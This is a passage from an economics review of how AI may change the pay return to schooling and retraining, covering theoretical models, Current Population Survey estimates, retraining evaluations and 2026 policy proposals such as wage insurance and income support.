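His equation can also illustrate Korinek's argument. Suppose AI does only graduates' work and doubles the effective supply of graduate labor. If the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers is 2, graduates' relative wage falls by 29 percent, and a college premium of 80 percent shrinks to 27 percent. Governments would not need to produce more graduates to reduce that pay gap, because AI would already have reduced it. But if AI doubles the supply of both kinds of labor, the premium doesn't change. AGI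 would do everyone's work, so the equation gives no reason to expect the premium to disappear.

### Which skills would gain

Economists have built several newer models of how AI would change the return to schooling before AI can do everything. In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, a version of the young workers paper discussed above, Chen and Meng (2026) assume that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output in a task, however skilled they are. They find that the return to schooling falls if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above 1, because AI makes the tasks it helps with cheaper, and rises if the elasticity is below 1, because AI makes those tasks more expensive. They say the true value of the elasticity is unresolved.

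The second half of this result, which seemed to promise rising returns in Korinek and Suh's economy, doesn't follow from Chen and Meng's own price formula. In that formula a task's price falls as its output grows, whatever the elasticity. Take an economy with equal amounts of two kinds of task, and let AI double the output of one:

| Elasticity of substitution | Price of the task AI helps with | Price of the other task |
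|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 56% | rises 78% |
| 2 | falls 15% | rises 21% |

The prices move in the same direction in both rows, and a lower elasticity only makes the changes larger. Whether schooling gains or loses value depends on which tasks it makes people more productive at. Its value falls if those are mostly tasks that AI also does, and rises if they are mostly other tasks. This fits Chen and Meng's broader prediction that pay could fall for computer science graduates and rise for nurses and managers. The elasticity doesn't change the direction in *Practice Makes Perfect* either, where the return to schooling falls at every elasticity the model allows.

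Chen and Meng also disagree with Korinek's expectation that degrees will lose value as signals. They predict that when AI makes everyone's work look alike, employers will rely more on credentials to tell applicants apart, so the reward for having a credential will grow. They say nobody has tested this yet. Even if they are right, the prediction would apply only while employers still care which person they hire.

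Wong (2026) argues in *The Skill Content of AI* that some valuable skills will stay human permanently, because AI learns from records and no record contains what a teacher senses when a student has stopped listening. When IKEA's chatbot took over about 47 percent of customer inquiries, the company retrained 8,500 call center workers as remote interior designers. In Wong's model, pay for skills that can't be learned from records rises as AI gets cheaper, and people invest more in acquiring them. The return to ordinary academic knowledge falls and then recovers, because the jobs that stay human require that knowledge as well as the unrecorded skills.

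However, Wong assumes that the limit is permanent when he gives AI no access to skills learned from personal experience. His main experimental example is a 2023 test of GPT-4, in which consultants using AI did worse on a task that involved interpreting an executive interview. A machine also might not need to feel what a teacher feels if it can learn which responses help by analyzing enough lessons. The example of IKEA's designers shows that displaced workers can move to better work, but it doesn't rule out AI eventually doing that work too.

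### Where the disagreement lies

Tawil attributes the wider debate about AI and jobs to disagreement over how fast AI will improve and spread, and how much new work it will create. He places Korinek among those who are alarmed, Acemoglu among those who are patient, and Autor among those who think AI could create more opportunities than it destroys.

For education, Wong and Restrepo disagree most sharply about whether any valuable work stays human. In Wong's account, the protected jobs pay more and more because the economy needs them and machines can't do them. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human worker, and that any work still left to people would pay less than the cost of automating it. He holds that pay for human work would keep rising only if the work were a bottleneck, and that machines take over the bottlenecks.

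The speed of automation relative to investment is just as uncertain. In the New York Times conversation, Korinek pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI as a sign that labor market disruption is coming. In his model with Suh, though, investment supports wages while automation can push them down. AI spending speeds up both, so its size alone does not show which effect will be stronger.

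The economists also often mean different things when they say that skills will lose value. Some mean the level of pay, and others mean the gap in pay between graduates and everyone else. Korinek's wage argument is about the level, but education loses its economic value only if the gap closes too. That requires the further assumption that schooling no longer makes one person more productive than another, which neither his paper nor his model with Suh establishes.

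## What schooling and retraining pay so far

In the American jobs most exposed to AI, the pay gap between workers with more and less schooling seems to have narrowed slightly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over roughly the same years, retraining seems to have raised displaced workers' earnings more than it used to. Because this evidence comes from an economy in which people still do most of the work, it can show whether something like Korinek's forecast has begun, but it can't test what happens after AGI.

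### The return to a year of schooling

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero test their theory that AI makes codified knowledge cheap. They use hourly pay from 2018 through June 2026 in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They rank occupations by how much the abilities they require overlap with what AI can do, using an index that predates ChatGPT. The top quarter includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, and the bottom quarter includes truck drivers, construction laborers and waiters.

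They estimate how much an extra year of schooling adds to pay among people in the same occupation, and how that return changed after November 2022. A change that hits both groups equally drops out of the comparison, as does a general rise or fall in the pay of exposed occupations. The returns, in log points per year of schooling, are:

| Occupations | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
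| Most exposed to AI | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Least exposed to AI | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The return in exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points relative to the others. A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, or about one percent for small changes. The standard error is 0.19, so the data are consistent with a fall of about 0.2 to 0.9 log points.

Four more years of schooling raise pay within an exposed occupation by about 32 percent at the new rate, down from about 35 percent at the old rate. If Korinek's "obsolescence of human capital" means a return of zero, the return has fallen about one fourteenth of the way to zero.

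The fall also hasn't grown steadily as AI has improved. It was 0.91 log points in the first year after ChatGPT's release, more than the average for the whole period. Such a large early fall would be odd if AI caused it, because few firms had had time to reorganize their work.

One reason to be careful with the estimate is that the survey doesn't record very high pay exactly. Until 2023 it recorded everyone above $2,884.61 a week at that figure, then began switching to a monthly average for top earners. This affects 11.5 percent of observations in exposed occupations but only 0.7 percent in the least exposed. The main estimate treats these workers' pay as unknown but above a threshold. Treating the new averages as each top earner's actual pay shrinks the fall to 0.09 log points. That check is deliberately harsh, because it gives all top earners in a month the same pay and so removes any effect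 of schooling on pay differences among them. A fairer check, which applies the old cap to every year, gives a fall of 0.53.

The other reason worries me less about the arithmetic than about the cause.

The same method finds a similar fall in returns to schooling when comparing the lowest and second-lowest quarters of the exposure ranking, which AI should have affected much less. That gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, while the gap in the main comparison was not. Even so, the result means that returns to schooling can move this much for reasons unrelated to AI. A working paper by Absawy, which *Practice Makes Perfect* cites, uses the same survey and finds a rising education premium. The findings may differ partly because the two papers treat top earners differently.

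The comparison also leaves out that many people go to college to get into a better-paid occupation. Before ChatGPT, pay in the most exposed group of occupations was roughly 90 percent (65 log points) higher than in the least exposed. The estimates imply that a worker in an exposed job with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earns about 3 percent less than they otherwise would have. Getting into these occupations therefore still seems to pay well.

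### Did AI make workers more equal?

Korinek's early evidence that skills were losing value came from experiments published in 2023. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped less skilled customer service agents most and did little for the best ones. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT similarly narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger professionals on writing tasks. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and they measured job performance, which does not necessarily determine pay.

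*Practice Makes Perfect* finds that in occupations exposed to AI, the pay gap between beginners and more experienced workers grew early in careers, though it should shrink if AI lets beginners work almost as well as experienced colleagues. The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers with three years of experience, barely changed at 15 years and fell by 0.12 at 25 years. These figures imply that the pay gap between a newcomer and someone with five years of experience widened by a little over 1 percent. The early rise is much weaker under another measure of AI exposure, and the late fall may have begun before ChatGPT.

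Changes in hiring could explain part of this. In a 2025 Stanford study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that early-career employment had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to other occupations, with no comparable change for senior workers. An AI tool can make beginners better at a task while reducing the number an employer needs. If employers keep only the most promising beginners, the young workers in the later wage data also differ in kind from those in the earlier data.

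Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to administrative records and found no effect on average earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent in the period they studied, though some workers' gains could have offset others' losses. Alex Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before employment, but the Stanford result suggests the reverse order, at least for young workers.

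The lower return to schooling fits Korinek's reading of the 2023 experiments, but the higher return to early experience does not. Both results concern AI as a tool that people use at work, while he forecasts machines that can do the work without them.

### What retraining has paid

General retraining programs have a poor reputation. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* reviews American public programs since the employment offices of 1933 and finds little evidence that they have worked.

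Programs aimed at specific sectors have done better. In 2022, Katz and three co-authors reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found substantial, lasting gains in earnings. The programs screened applicants and trained them for better-paid jobs in industries that were hiring, so the results may not carry over to everyone who loses a job. Such programs also depend on knowing which industries will keep hiring, which gets harder if AI improves quickly.

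The most relevant study of AI and retraining found more encouraging results for general programs. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, used records of training funded by the federal Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act from 2012 to 2024. They compared trainees with similar workers who had sought help but received only job search assistance. Trainees from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. Trainees from less exposed occupations had consistently high gains.

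A gain of $12,000 a year is large for these workers. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), the most common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. The study is therefore weak evidence of how retraining would affect a lawyer or a software developer. The trainees also weren't chosen at random, and people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who only ask for help finding a job.

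The trainees gained mainly by moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and less by learning skills that complement AI. In the study's first version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), exposed workers who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. Between 25 and 40 percent of occupations were "AI retrainable", meaning their workers earned more after moving to more AI-intensive work. The results only modestly support Korinek's advice to learn AI skills first, though working in an AI-intensive occupation isn't quite the same as being AI-literate.

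The first version also found that the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when labor markets were tightest. Employers short of workers may hire newly trained applicants they would otherwise turn down. If that explains the rise from $1,000 to $3,000, the gains could shrink when many people are looking for work, which is when governments would most want retraining to succeed.

### When the safer jobs run out

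A retraining program that works by moving people to safer jobs stops working if no safer jobs remain. Past evaluations can't test this, because other jobs were available to the participants in all of them.

Before that point, retraining could become more valuable. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay in other occupations rises by about 51 percent relative to pay in cognitive ones by 2030, so a successful move out of cognitive work would be worth much more than it is now. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in that scenario. If robots could then do the remaining jobs, the benefit of moving would disappear. A rising return to retraining is therefore compatible with Korinek's forecast, much as rising wages are in his model with Suh.

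The payoff from retraining also depends on how many people retrain. One customer service agent who becomes an electrician has almost no effect on electricians' pay, but a million would compete with each other and with existing electricians. Evaluations that compare trainees with similar workers don't capture this effect if wages fall for both groups.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* uses the characteristics of workers in each occupation to estimate how well they could handle a change of job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 23.9 million have above-median capacity to adapt. That capacity would help if AI displaced people in some occupations while others kept hiring. The measure doesn't account for the supply of jobs, though, so a high capacity to adapt wouldn't help much after AGI.

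### Teaching the skills that AI automates

Schools face a related problem because they have to choose which skills to teach years before students use them. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that AI could push schools toward the wrong choice, because the skills that AI tutors make easier to teach may be the same ones that AI automates at work. His main example is programming. Students can learn to code faster with AI, but AI coding tools also reduce what employers pay for beginners' code.

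In Peterson's model, a planner divides students' time between skills. A naive planner gives more time to a skill that AI makes easier to teach, without considering that AI will later lower the wage for that skill. An informed planner considers both effects. As AI spreads through the workplace, their choices differ more, and the naive planner's students end up with more of the skill that is losing value.

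If learning with AI replaces the effort through which students develop persistence, they could lose a trait that employers still value and schools rarely measure. Education planners could also steer students toward a middle level of skill that AI has just automated, when basic literacy or advanced training would serve them better.

Peterson's evidence is weak. He asked 20 educators to rate how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, then compared their answers for 90 skills with a language model's ranking of which skills AI would replace over the next five to ten years. The rank correlation was 0.377, which means the two rankings put a randomly chosen pair of skills in the same order roughly 69 percent of the time. Skills with set procedures and checkable answers tended to score high on both. But both rankings may reflect the same popular beliefs about AI, and neither measures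 wages or what students learned.

The argument applies to the years before AGI, when some skills lose value and others keep it. If machines could do everything, a planner couldn't avoid the problem by choosing different skills. AI tutoring would still make education cheaper. Peterson cites randomized trials in which students using AI tutors gained as much as they would from one to two years of ordinary schooling. He also cites evidence that students who rely on AI to solve problems can do worse once they lose access to it. If the gains last, education could remain worthwhile at a lower financial return, because it would take less time and money.

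### Where retraining fits in the 2026 proposals

Money for retraining is growing despite the mixed evidence. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that RAISE US, a new bipartisan nonprofit, was starting with more than $500 million for education and training. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic. The group plans to start in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah and to connect schools more closely with employers.

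Policy researchers mostly want retraining as one measure among several. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) gives "let's train everyone for the jobs of the future" as an example of a silver bullet. It proposes slowing some automation, steering workers and employers toward less vulnerable work, strengthening the safety net and, if necessary, changing the role of paid work. Training belongs mainly to the second group. Brookings wants it permanently available alongside income replacement that people could use several times in a career, and doesn't rank one above the other. It singles out nursing and the skilled trades as fields with shortages that people could retrain to fill now.

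The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* combines higher unemployment benefits with several kinds of retraining. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no reason to delay policies that would help workers today.

Another option is wage insurance, which pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference from their old pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites an estimate that the US program for workers displaced by trade raised the probability of employment by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself. The evidence for general retraining programs is weaker. But like retraining, wage insurance only helps people who find a new job. Only income support helps people who can't find any job, which is why it matters most in Korinek's AGI scenarios.

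In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies, partly by how well they would hold up across different scenarios. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title covers 24 policies and scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy almost without human labor. It recommends a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level, as the anchor of a "least regret" strategy, supported by targeted industrial policy. The ratings come from an automated multi-agent evaluation, so they are closer to structured judgment than to evidence of the policies' effects.

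In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), companies automate past the point that would maximize their combined profits, because laid-off workers buy less. Retraining partly corrects this, while a basic income doesn't change companies' incentives to automate. Only a tax on automation corrects it fully. But the comparison uses total profits and gives no direct weight to workers' welfare, which is the main reason to want a basic income.

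Anthropic ties its recommendations to how bad unemployment gets. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends training grants, wage insurance and looser occupational licensing for a scenario with 5 percent unemployment. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), also from Anthropic, advises that if retraining could no longer restore full employment, policymakers should consider how fast to let companies roll out AI.
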